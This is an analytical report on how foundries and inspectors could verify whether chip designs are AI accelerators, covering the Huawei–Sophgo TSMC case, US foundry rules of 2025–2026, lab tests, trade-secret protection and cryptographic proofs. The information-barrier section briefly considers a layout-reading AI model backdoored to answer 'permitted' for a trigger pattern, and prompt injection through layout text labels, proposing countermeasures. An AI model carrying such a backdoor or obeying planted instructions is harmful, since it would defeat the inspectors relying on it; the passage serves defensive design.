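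No public source reports that Huawei or Sophgo disguised the layout. The House committee's letter says that before 2025, Chinese companies or their front companies "could simply lie" to foundries about a chip's specifications and its end user. If so, the deception was in the paperwork. The letter is a politician's argument for stricter enforcement rather than the result of an investigation, but US regulators have since acted on the same diagnosis. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that under a rule issued in November 2026, foundries can no longer rely on the customer's stated specifications to judge a design's performance.

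DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reports that TSMC went to US authorities after receiving a suspicious order that resembled the Ascend processor, which suggests that TSMC could recognize the design. Other accounts say that TechInsights' call prompted the notice. Both could be true, if TSMC compared its orders with the Ascend after hearing from TechInsights. In either version, once there was a reason to look, someone used information TSMC already had to match a Sophgo order to a Huawei chip within weeks of the discovery.

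The evidence therefore suggests that TSMC didn't check what the chip was, rather than that it checked and couldn't tell. This isn't conclusive, because TSMC's internal checks remain private and Sophgo may have supplied a convincing false explanation. TSMC's legal department might also have decided that the chip as declared was permitted, in which case its engineers could have known it was an accelerator.

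### Matching the design against known accelerators

An independent reviewer could have used Huawei's earlier chip as a reference. The original Ascend 910 went on sale in 2019, so anyone could have bought one and taken it apart years before Sophgo's orders. TechInsights lists a report, dated July 2024, on the chip's floorplan, the arrangement of its main blocks. According to the summary, the processor was made on TSMC's N7+ process and has interfaces for high-bandwidth memory and "Tensor cube blocks", Huawei's matrix multipliers. TechInsights worked from a finished chip, and a reviewer with the design file could have found the same blocks with much less effort.

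It is less clear how closely Sophgo's die resembled the original. A reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware article quotes an earlier article from the same outlet, which said that TSMC made the original Ascend 910 die again in 2023 and 2024. If so, a reviewer with the old design could have compared the files and found them nearly identical. But the quoted article also said that TSMC had nothing to do with the 910C, which the 2025 teardown contradicted. Huawei rated the original processor at 256 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, compared with 390 trillion for each die in a 910C, so it had probably redesigned the die.

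A redesign would defeat a search for identical shapes, but some features would probably survive. Huawei's large AI cores each contain a block that performs 4,096 sixteen-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, arranged as 16 × 16 × 16. The original 910 had 32 of these cores, or about 131,000 multipliers. Its four stacks of high-bandwidth memory needed 4,096 data lines, more than ten times as many as in an RTX 4090. A reviewer could search a new layout for large repeated cores with multiplier blocks of that size and shape, next to wide memory interfaces. A match would justify asking Sophgo for the circuit code and an account of how it developed the chip, though it would not prove that the die was Huawei's, since another company could choose the same dimensions.

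If TSMC still had the files from which it made the original 910, it had an even better reference, though confidentiality terms could have stopped it from using one customer's design to screen another's. An outside reviewer with a library compiled from teardowns wouldn't have that problem, and wouldn't lose $500 million of orders by raising an objection.

Matching a design to a known chip can also reveal who owns the design, which the chip's type can't. Suppose Huawei had ordered through a front company in a country where customers didn't need a license for AI chips. A reviewer who only classified the design would have reported an accelerator from a permitted customer, and the foundry could have gone ahead, but one who recognized Huawei's cores would have had grounds to stop the order. If Huawei had used a new core that it had never sold, though, reviewers would have had nothing to compare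 it with, and only investigating the customer could have revealed Huawei's involvement.

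## Design checks in US foundry rules, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, three months after TSMC reported the Sophgo dies, the United States issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which changed what a foundry must do before it ships an advanced chip. The rule is the closest thing in force to a check of chip type at the factory, but foundries don't have to read a design to comply with it. Compliance depends mainly on who designed the chip and how big the packaged product will be.

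### From warning signs to a presumption

Foundries used to start from what the customer declared and look further if something seemed wrong. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Red Flag 19 to its list of red flags, which are warning signs that oblige a company to investigate before it ships. It covered any chip meant for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A foundry that saw both had to assume the order probably needed a license, whatever the customer said about performance, and either resolve the doubt or ask BIS.

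By January 2025, BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and the red flag gave foundries no guidance on those chips. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to package it into a product that exceeded the limits.

Under the 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip must now presume that the chip belongs in paragraph a of the US definition of AI chips, the more tightly controlled category. "Advanced" means made with a process at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors. The company must also presume that the designer made or markets the chip for data centers. This prevents a customer from claiming the exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 just by saying that the chip isn't for data centers.

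The presumption mainly affects shipments from a foundry to a chip designer or packaging house. It doesn't apply to several categories of finished computer equipment that BIS lists separately.

### How a foundry can overcome the presumption

The simplest way is for the chip to come from a designer that BIS has approved. The 2025 rule named 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Boeing and BAE Systems. Before listing them, US agencies considered each company's export record, ownership, headquarters and history of buying advanced chips. An approved designer can attest to its own chip's TPP and performance density. The companies that design most of the world's AI chips can therefore still establish a chip's type by declaring it.

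A second group, authorized designers, didn't have to apply for anything at first. A company qualified if its headquarters were in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS considers cooperative on export controls, as long as its ultimate parent company wasn't based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS wrote that the qualifying places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most business could continue without a license.

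In return, authorized designers have to give the foundry information that it passes to BIS every quarter. The reports list product names, model numbers if known, and quantities sold. They also include a vetting form with questions about the customer rather than the chip's design, such as whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. A "yes" that the foundry can't explain counts as a red flag.

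If the designer has neither status, the foundry can rely on the size of the chip. It has to package the die itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS raised the limit for later years, but only for packages without HBM. It will be 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The rule's preamble doesn't give a figure for 2028.)

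A packaging house can make the same attestation if it is on another BIS list, which originally had 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

| Route | Who attests | To what | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | The designer | TPP and performance density | None |
| Authorized designer | The designer, through the foundry's reports | Its identity, and the chips it buys | None |
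| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry | Transistor count, and absence of HBM where that matters | 30 billion, rising later for packages without HBM |
| Packaging by an approved house | The packaging house | The same | The same |

A foundry that can't use any of these routes must treat the chip as a restricted AI chip and apply for a license if the destination requires one.

### Why BIS chose a transistor count

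BIS considered design files and decided against relying on them. It understood that contracts could forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's confidential information, such as the design file, and added that it "can be challenging to assess the performance" of a chip from that file. BIS preferred measures that someone at the factory could verify. The foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can learn the transistor count by asking the packaging house.

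BIS objects to design files in two sentences of the preamble, and neither objection rules out design review. A law that overrides contracts would remove the legal obstacle. The technical objection concerns performance, which depends partly on clock speed and other settings that aren't in the layout. BIS didn't say that a foundry would struggle to tell an accelerator from a phone processor. Showing that a chip has too few multipliers to be restricted is easier than calculating its TPP.

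The transistor count also makes it possible to detect a powerful processor split into several dies, which inspecting a single die can't do. In the earlier example, each of the eight 100-square-millimeter dies falls below every US threshold, so a reviewer at the foundry might approve all of them. At packaging, however, somebody has to add up their transistors. On a process that fits 90 million transistors on a square millimeter, each die would count as 9 billion and the package as 72 billion, more than twice the limit.

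The rule defines a die's approximate transistor count as its area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit on a square millimeter, so nobody counts the transistors themselves. In practice, this is a limit on area that gets stricter as processes improve. The table uses rough densities for four process generations.

| Process | Assumed transistors per square millimeter | Largest total die area under 30 billion | Under 40 billion |
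|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nanometers | 30 million | 1,000 square millimeters | 1,333 |
| 7 nanometers | 90 million | 333 | 444 |
| 5 nanometers | 140 million | 214 | 286 |
| 3 nanometers | 200 million | 150 | 200 |

A foundry can apply this test by measuring the die, without opening the design file. The test usually overstates the number of transistors because real chips don't pack them as tightly as the process allows. At 140 million transistors per square millimeter, the H100's 814-square-millimeter die would count as having 114 billion, although it has 80 billion.

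The test would almost certainly have stopped Huawei's orders. Each die had a TPP of about 6,240. To fit that into 333 square millimeters on a 7-nanometer process, Huawei would have needed roughly the performance density of an H100, which NVIDIA makes on a newer process.

It works less well for smaller accelerators. Based on the figures given earlier, the H100 has a performance density of about 19.5. A 5-nanometer die with the same density could have a TPP of about 4,200 and still fit under the 214-square-millimeter limit. Such a chip would be well inside the US controls if it were for data centers, and its package could even include HBM. Four of these chips on a circuit board would have about as much computing speed as one H100.

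BIS claimed only that a chip is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip if an approved packaging house confirms that it is below the limit. Passing the test makes the customer's statement about performance credible enough for the foundry to go ahead without a license, but it doesn't make a restricted chip legal.

The test can also stop harmless chips, because it measures size rather than function. Large server processors and many network chips would fail it. Phone processors pass for now, but on a future process with 300 million transistors per square millimeter, a phone chip of 110 square millimeters would count as having 33 billion transistors. That is over the present limit but under the 35 billion limit that will apply in 2027 to packages without HBM. This would not affect approved designers such as Apple and Qualcomm, but it might affect a small company without that status.

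### Delays and doubts about the rule

BIS asked for comments by March 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for US chip companies, used part of its response to complain about broader trade policy. It wrote that American chip companies were at a disadvantage because other governments were negotiating better access to foreign markets while the United States had negotiated none (SIA, 2025).

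The lenient treatment of authorized designers was supposed to be temporary. The original rule required them to apply for approved status by April 13, 2026, and let applicants keep their authorized status for 180 days while they waited. A few days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved it to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. The bureau expected the delay to produce about 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

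A designer in Europe or Japan that misses the December deadline can still use foundries through the routes based on transistor counts, but only for chips under the limit.

A bigger doubt was whether the rule was still in force. The foundry rule relied on a worldwide license requirement for AI chips that first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published the same week. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A foundry could then argue that it no longer needed a license to send advanced dies to an unapproved designer outside China, and so had no presumption to overcome.

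John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised this with BIS in August 2026. He wrote that, as far as the committee knew, foundries including TSMC had followed the rule, but he worried that one might adopt the other reading or use the confusion as a defense against a penalty.

The letter suggested two solutions. BIS could publish a clarification like the one it issued on May 31 for companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. That guidance covers AI chips and products that contain them, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). Or BIS could formally cancel the Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries and packaging companies. Moolenaar also asked BIS whether it had found any chips diverted because a foundry had not followed the rule.

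### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its answer on November 19, 2026, in a rule that mainly cancels the Diffusion Rule formally and restricts data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also changes the foundry presumption, which confirms that BIS considers the presumption to be in force. BIS's summary doesn't mention the separate worldwide requirement that Moolenaar had proposed.

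이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, that some designers can no longer use transistor counts to overcome the presumption, whether the attestation comes from the foundry or from an approved packaging house. This applies to designers located in China, Russia and other countries that already needed licenses for AI chips, and to those whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. It also applies to five countries that BIS added because of the risk of diversion: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

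The only remaining route for these designers is to become approved or authorized. Criteria that BIS set in 2025 exclude companies with a Chinese parent from both, so those companies need a license for every advanced chip, including phone chips. An independent designer in Singapore can still apply for approval.

Foundries reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that TSMC ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained a US license. Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometer processes unless their chips include HBM or need advanced packaging. TSMC's guidance is stricter than the presumption, which doesn't cover these older processes.

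TSMC's staff must also examine more closely where customers operate, who owns them, who packages their chips and how the chips travel. The checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States and Europe. These are checks on companies and paperwork, and both kinds of check failed in the Sophgo case.

Samsung's affected customers include Baidu's AI chip business Kunlun and TikTok owner ByteDance, according to a Financial Times report cited in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). Not all of their shipments have stopped, and the scale of the pause is unclear. TSMC had also put some non-Chinese designers' shipments on hold while it reviewed them, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026).

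The pause affects many products besides AI chips. Morales lists phones, televisions and cars among the products at risk, and notes that the 16- and 14-nanometer processes are about ten years old. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected the US government to grant licenses for consumer phone chips, but thought waiting for them could seriously disrupt production.

The rule isn't necessarily final. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

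### Why BIS stopped accepting the counts

Reuters reported that TSMC could previously check the computing power and other technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs to determine whether they fell outside US controls. Under the November rule, it can no longer do this for the affected customers. The US government seems to have tried design review and then abandoned it.

That probably overstates what TSMC did. The 2025 rule only required a foundry to attest to the number of transistors and, in some cases, the absence of HBM. 박 likewise describes independent packaging and testing companies confirming that products weren't controlled, which doesn't involve reading a layout. TSMC may have gone further and estimated computing power from the design, since a chip that passes the transistor test can still exceed the US limits. But neither Reuters nor BIS has described how it would have done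 this, so there is no record of a design check.

TSMC can still use a count to clear a chip for a small German designer that BIS has never approved. Whether BIS accepts TSMC's count depends on where the designer or its parent company is based. This suggests that BIS distrusts the customers more than the counts, since it would presumably have stopped accepting counts for everyone if it had lost confidence in them.

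Distrust of customers is only part of the explanation, though. When TSMC packages a chip itself, it can measure the transistor count without relying on the customer, so a Chinese company can't get past the limit by lying about its die. BIS wrote in 2025 that a foundry in that position would "know definitively" whether the chip was over the limit.

But a chip can be accurately counted as under the transistor limit and still be useful for AI. A Reuters source said that some Chinese AI chip designers were using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, although Reuters couldn't verify the arrangements. 이 says the change was meant to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from splitting up AI chips to stay under the limit. If so, officials may have worried less about false counts than about AI chips that were accurately counted as under the limit. BIS chose to require a license for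 every advanced chip that Chinese designers order, rather than lower the limit for them.

This suggests a wish for control. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced chip factories elsewhere. A licensing officer can consider the customer, the chip's purpose and the state of relations with China, none of which a transistor count can show. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The release discusses remote access to data centers and doesn't mention foundries. This makes a technical reassessment of chip measurements an unlikely motive, though the evidence is hardly conclusive.

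The public evidence suggests that the November rule reflects both distrust of some customers and a preference for deciding their orders case by case. The rule provides little evidence that design checks don't work, because neither version of the foundry rule required them.

The new rule may create a use for design checks. A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make a phone processor has lost its only standard way to prove that the chip is small. It now has to convince a licensing officer, and it might help to show that the layout has only a small fraction of an H100's multipliers and data lines to memory. An independent reviewer could report those numbers without handing over the layout. BIS's summary doesn't provide for such a review, but BIS could make one a condition of a license.

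A treaty between the United States and China would need this kind of evidence more than BIS does. BIS can sort designers by where they are headquartered because only the US government has to trust the result. If each government suspects the other's companies, they would not agree on a list of trusted designers, and inspectors would have to judge the chip itself.

### Laboratory tests of finished chips

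BIS is more willing to rely on measurement when American companies sell finished chips to China. In January 2026, it stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for products such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X and began reviewing applications case by case. BIS (2026) justified this as a way to preserve US leadership in AI. The new policy requires the independent laboratory tests described earlier before a shipment leaves the United States.

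The other conditions have little to do with the chip's type. According to the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Exporters must also certify that the sales won't take foundry capacity away from chips for American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

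The law firm Pillsbury points out that the policy applies only to exports from the United States. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States before going to China. The route is inconvenient, but it allows an American laboratory to inspect the chips and American officials to act if something is wrong.

A laboratory test has several advantages over a foundry's transistor count. The laboratory can run the chip and measure its speed, which is much closer than die area to the criteria in the US definition. It can also examine the package as sold, including memory that the layout doesn't show. The laboratory doesn't earn money from making the chip, although its independence depends partly on who pays for the tests.

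The products are also easier to check than a new chip from an unknown Chinese designer, because NVIDIA and AMD sell the same models in the United States, where anyone can buy one for comparison.

The main disadvantage of laboratory testing is that it can't happen until the foundry has made the chip. That matters little for exports from the United States, because the government can refuse to let the chips leave. It would matter more under a treaty that covered a country's own foundries, because the chips would already be in the country that wasn't supposed to have them.

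Testing could start earlier if a foundry made a small first batch, packaged a few dies and sent them to a laboratory while it held back the rest of the order. Most designs need a revision before volume production anyway. For a phone processor with an urgent launch date, a few extra weeks of testing might still be quicker than a license application.

A laboratory can only measure the chip as its maker has configured it, so a powerful die with a capped clock speed or disabled units could pass. Someone would have to look at the layout to find unused units. A reviewer could count the multipliers in the design file and tell the laboratory what speed to expect, and a chip that ran far slower would need an explanation.

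## Trade secrets in design files and ways to check without disclosing them

A reviewer has to open a design file to count its multipliers, and the file's owner has good reasons to object. Design review therefore requires terms that the foundry's customers and their governments accept. Those terms could let a reviewer see the whole layout, a few numbers, or only a yes-or-no answer.

### What a design file discloses

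A layout shows a competitor how the designer arranged the chip, including how many processing clusters it has, how much memory sits beside the multipliers, and how data moves between them. The competitor couldn't just manufacture the chip from the file, because each layout fits one manufacturing process. SMIC, China's largest foundry, would have to redraw most of a TSMC layout before using it. But an engineer studying the file could learn which ideas had worked and reuse the best ones.

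The file also reveals a company's plans, since it reaches the foundry months before the product goes on sale. Once it is on sale, anyone can buy the chip and take it apart. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which protects American chip layouts from copying, lets competitors study a chip and use what they learn in an original layout. But reverse engineering a chip made on a recent process is slow and expensive, and a competitor with a copy of the design file would not have to do it.

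Parts of the layout belong to other companies, such as the vendors of licensed blocks, so the designer's consent to a review wouldn't be enough. The standard cells and the table that identifies the layers usually belong to the foundry, which may guard them more closely than a customer's circuit. Several customers can also share one set of masks. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) describes multi-project wafers, on which customers split the cost of making prototypes. An inspector who opened the mask data for one design on such a wafer could see the others too.

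Governments also worry that a reviewer who understood a chip well enough might find a security flaw in it, such as a way to read its encryption keys, and pass that on to an intelligence agency. Finding such a flaw takes much more work than counting multipliers, but AI agents that reconstruct circuits are reducing that work. Some customers also design military chips, and a treaty would probably have to exempt those or include a way to check them without showing them to anyone.

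### Who sees the file now

Foundry staff can already open their customers' design files, and security researchers have long treated this as a threat. *Encrypt Flip-Flop* (2018) warns that someone at the foundry could reverse engineer a GDSII file and claim to own the design. *ASSURE* (2020), which proposes a form of logic locking, describes the foundry as the first place where an attacker could copy a chip designed by a trustworthy company.

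It also mentions split manufacturing, in which the designer has different foundries make different parts of a chip so that no foundry has the complete layout. A reviewer at one of those foundries wouldn't have the complete layout either.

Most customers rely on contracts to protect their design files. Hashemi, Roy and colleagues point out in *Garbled EDA* (2022) that block vendors, designers, software companies and foundries all have reasons to distrust one another, and that non-disclosure agreements discourage theft but don't physically prevent it. An industry standard, IEEE 1735, encrypts licensed circuit code so that only approved design software can read it. But researchers have recovered protected code by exploiting the software's behavior, and have extracted the secret keys from the software.

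A foundry also protects customers' files because it would lose business if they leaked. An inspectorate has no customers to lose, and its employees might come from a rival country whose government could reward them for a leak instead of punishing them.

### Documented thefts

The best-known recent case involved TSMC's manufacturing secrets. According to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report, an engineer left TSMC for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and wanted to help the company win TSMC's orders. From August 2023, this engineer repeatedly asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops, then photographed the screens with a phone. Another engineer, who wasn't authorized to use the database, logged in with colleagues' passwords without their knowledge and photographed more files. The material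 included details of TSMC's 2-nanometer process.

In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced these two engineers to 10 and 6 years in prison, and Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected their appeals in July. Two colleagues who had opened files to be photographed received 3 and 2 years. A Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended sentence of 10 months for destroying evidence (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*).

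In another case, still at the allegation stage, prosecutors charged four former TSMC employees in July 2026 with stealing confidential technology to transfer it to China (Chen 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). One of them, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 documents (James 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). Prosecutors say they found the case while investigating an alleged spy network with links to the Chinese military.

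Employees have stolen chip designs too. In 2022 an American jury convicted Haoyang Yu, a former engineer at Analog Devices, of possessing the company's stolen design for a microwave chip. Yu had started a business selling similar products. Foundries have also benefited from theft. In 2020 the Taiwanese foundry UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American memory company, and paid a fine of $60 million. An engineer UMC hired from Micron had brought hundreds of confidential files.

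None of these convictions was for selling a customer's layout from inside a foundry, which is mildly reassuring, although a careful thief might have gone undetected. The thieves were employees, and most had permission to see at least some of what they took. Inspectors would also have permission to see the files they check.

### Design files as controlled technology

Even if every company agreed to a review, showing a file to a foreign inspector could be illegal. The ESD Alliance (2026), a trade group for companies that make chip-design software, explained in a webinar that US export rules control "technology" as well as goods. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and it can include drawings and computer-aided design files. A layout for an AI accelerator would almost certainly count as technology.

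Under American rules, sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and so is letting someone abroad open it on a shared drive. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", unless that person is a permanent resident. A factory tour can also be a deemed export if visitors see enough of the technology. Similar rules apply when controlled technology is released abroad to a citizen of a third country, so showing a Chinese inspector an NVIDIA layout at TSMC in Taiwan might require an American license. China also restricts exports of technology and state secrets, so an American who wanted to see a Huawei design would have a similar problem.

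Governments that wanted inspections could remove this obstacle. US export rules already have an exception for items that international chemical weapons inspectors need for official inspections, and a chip treaty could require each member to adopt a similar one. The exception would be easier to justify if inspectors received only the result of the check, not the design file.

### Precedents for showing secrets to officials

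American companies can already register their chip layouts with the US Copyright Office under the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. For a chip that is on sale, the owner submits sample chips and an image of each layer. If some layers contain trade secrets, the owner can withhold up to two in every five, and may instead send images of those layers with the secret parts blocked out, as long as more remains visible than hidden.

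This arrangement works for registration, which only has to identify the layout in case of a lawsuit, but not for design review, because a customer could withhold the layers that show the transistors. The images also don't reveal much about modern chips. The rules require a magnification of at least 20 times, and at 20 times a line 20 nanometers wide would be 400 nanometers wide on the page, far too narrow to see.

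The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a closer precedent because its inspectors enter private companies' plants. A country can reject particular inspectors in advance, and inspectors sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A member that accuses another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of almost any site. During the inspection, the host can use "managed access" to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

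The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to whether a sample contains banned chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn a company's recipes. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

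Managed access has had little testing in challenge inspections, its most difficult setting, because no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. It also works best when the secret and the evidence are in different places. Staff at a chemical plant can cover a control panel without hiding a tank of nerve agent, but a chip's multipliers may be both the evidence and the secret.

Nuclear inspections offer some encouragement. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced weaker ones. For example, the two countries inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before extending inspections to long-range missiles. Foundries could likewise begin with modest checks on ordinary commercial designs and add stricter ones as inspectors and customers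 gained experience.

### Viewing without copies

The simplest arrangement is to let inspectors read the file on a computer at the foundry and take away only their conclusions. Scher and colleagues propose similar rules for inspecting AI training code. Microsoft has accepted a comparable arrangement since 2003, letting officials from several governments, including China's, read the source code of Windows under controlled conditions.

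Inspectors would learn as much as they had time to read. With analysis software on the foundry's computer, they could reconstruct parts of the circuit and count the multipliers. This method protects the customer's trade secrets less than any of the alternatives.

They couldn't easily steal a whole chip by photographing the screen, the way the TSMC thieves photographed documents. At 10 nanometers per pixel, one layer of an H100 would take about 8 trillion pixels, or a million photographs of a high-resolution monitor. But a multiply-accumulate unit of 20,000 transistors would fit on one screen, so one photograph per layer would capture a circuit that the designer might have spent years refining.

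Guards could take away phones and record which files inspectors opened, but an experienced engineer could probably still redraw the chip's floorplan from memory that evening. If the design leaked later, the customer would have trouble proving who was responsible.

The inspectors also have to trust the foundry. A foundry that wanted to deceive them could show them the layout of a phone processor while it made masks for something else, or alter the analysis software so that it missed some multipliers. The inspectors would want to install their own software, and the foundry would want to check that it didn't secretly save the layout.

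### Reporting a few measurements

The foundry could keep the design file closed and report only the numbers that best distinguish AI accelerators from other chips, such as the multiplier count and the number of data lines to memory. This would reveal little that is secret, because competitors can measure a chip's area and count its contacts once it is on sale, and inspectors only need to know whether the multiplier count is above the limit.

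This method depends on somebody calculating the numbers honestly. If the designer does it, the inspector is again relying on the customer's declaration, which is what failed in the Sophgo case. A foundry could calculate them from the submitted file, but it has a financial interest in the order. Inspectors can check die area and external contacts on a finished wafer, but not the number of multipliers.

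Inspectors might limit what they see of a design by checking randomly selected parts of it, an approach borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose they viewed 1,000 random squares of a phone processor's layout, each a tenth of a millimeter across. They would see about 9 percent of a 110-square-millimeter die. If 50,000 multipliers took up 5 percent of the die, they would appear in about 50 of the squares. A third as many multipliers would appear in about 17. That difference is too large to be chance, so the inspectors could estimate the count without seeing the rest of the chip. The foundry would have to finalize the layout before learning which squares the inspectors had chosen. The inspectors would still see some multipliers up close.

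The parties also have to define exactly what they are measuring. Foundries fill empty areas of a layout with dummy transistors that do nothing, because a chip's surface polishes more evenly when its features are evenly spread. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS hadn't said whether dummies count toward the 30 billion limit. The area-based estimate that BIS allows avoids this question, but software that counted every transistor in a layout would need a rule on whether to include dummies.

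The association points out that a packaging house may have to attest to the finished product before it receives the wafers, and so before it can measure the package. An inspector who relied on that attestation would learn only what the customer plans to build.

### A neutral reviewer

An independent organization could read the whole file and tell inspectors only the chip's type. The foundry's customer would have to trust one small group of engineers instead of the employees of a rival government. Inspectors would have more reason to believe this answer than one from the foundry.

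Huawei and the United Kingdom tried a version of this with telecommunications equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in England where engineers with British security clearances examined its source code. Huawei owned and funded the center, while a board led by the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supervised the work. The engineers found many security problems, which suggests they were reasonably independent. But in 2018 the board warned that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the engineers couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

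Finding neutral engineers would be harder for advanced chips. Most people who can interpret a modern layout have worked for a chip designer, a foundry or a design-software company, and most of those companies are in countries with a stake in the result. The treaty could set up a team of engineers from the United States, China and other countries, and let each government reject individual members. But every rejection would shrink a small pool of experts, and a mixed team could disagree about an unusual chip.

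The organization would also be an attractive target for spies, because it might hold every chip company's designs. IEEE 1735 failed in a similar way, since it relied on design software as the trusted intermediary and attackers extracted the secrets from the software. Reviewers could reduce the danger by working at the foundry and keeping no files, but then any library of past designs they used for comparison could include only chips already on sale.

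### Software behind an information barrier

An information barrier is equipment that examines secret data and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. Nuclear scientists developed the idea to check warheads. Radiation measurements can confirm that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but detailed ones would also reveal something about the warhead's design. The United States and Russia worked on barriers with the International Atomic Energy Agency in the late 1990s, and Britain and Norway later built one together. Their device measured gamma rays inside a closed box and showed only a green or red light. Governments have tested these barriers, but no arms treaty has relied on one to confirm a warhead.

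The hard part is getting both sides to trust the box. The host fears that it secretly records the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to always show a green light. The inspector would like to take it apart after the test, but the host can't allow that because the box may still contain secret data.

Britain and Norway therefore designed the equipment jointly. The two sides can also build several identical boxes and let the inspector pick one for the test and others to take home and examine. A host that had rigged only some of the boxes would risk getting caught, and the box exposed to the secret never has to leave the host's site. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a detector around a 1970s processor, reasoning that nobody designing a chip then would have hidden a back door in it to defeat a future warhead inspection.

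For design review, the barrier would be a computer with no network connection. The foundry would load its confidential table of layers and the layout. An agreed program would extract the netlist, count the multipliers and data lines, and display "permitted" or "restricted". The inspector wouldn't see the customer's design, and neither the customer nor the inspector would see the foundry's process data.

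This would be easier than checking a warhead in some ways. Both sides could test the program on designs that aren't secret, including published accelerators. They could also run it on two computers, one supplied by each side, and investigate any differences in the results.

The program would be far more complicated, however. A warhead detector compares a few radiation levels with agreed thresholds, while a chip reader has to recognize circuits that the designer may have disguised. An AI agent might do this well, but neither government could rule out that someone had trained its model to output "permitted" for any layout containing a particular pattern of shapes. A customer could also put instructions to the model in the layout's text labels, so the computer should delete all text before passing the file to the model.

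A short program that both sides can read line by line could check each multiplier the AI model finds and measure how much logic remains unexplained. If the rule limited the amount of unexplained logic, a model that deliberately overlooked multipliers couldn't hide many of them.

A bare answer is also hard to dispute. If the computer labeled a phone processor "restricted", the customer might have to open the file to prove it wrong. Inspectors couldn't tell whether a "permitted" design had passed easily or come within a few multipliers of the limit. The answer protects the customer only if the question stays fixed. An inspector who could keep changing the limit could find the exact number of multipliers, for any number up to 131,000, with only 17 yes-or-no answers.

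### Cryptographic proofs about a hidden design

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone who holds a secret prove a statement about it to another person without revealing anything else. The chip's owner could in principle use one to show that a design was under a limit without putting the file on anyone else's equipment. The inspector would have to trust the mathematics behind the proof instead of a sealed box.

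Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, built a system that proves a hidden circuit does the same thing as a public specification. It starts by joining the two circuits. They receive the same inputs, and extra gates compare each pair of outputs:

z = (y₁ XOR y₁′) OR (y₂ XOR y₂′) OR …

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the specification's outputs, and y₁′, y₂′ and so on are the hidden circuit's outputs. The signal z is 1 only if at least one pair differs. If no input can make z equal 1, the circuits are equivalent.

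Software then translates the combined circuit into a long list of conditions called clauses, such as "a is true or b is false", and adds the condition that z is 1. If the circuits are equivalent, no assignment of true and false can satisfy every clause. To prove this, the owner derives new clauses from old ones. For example, "x or a" and "not x or b" together imply "a or b". The proof is complete when these steps produce a contradiction.

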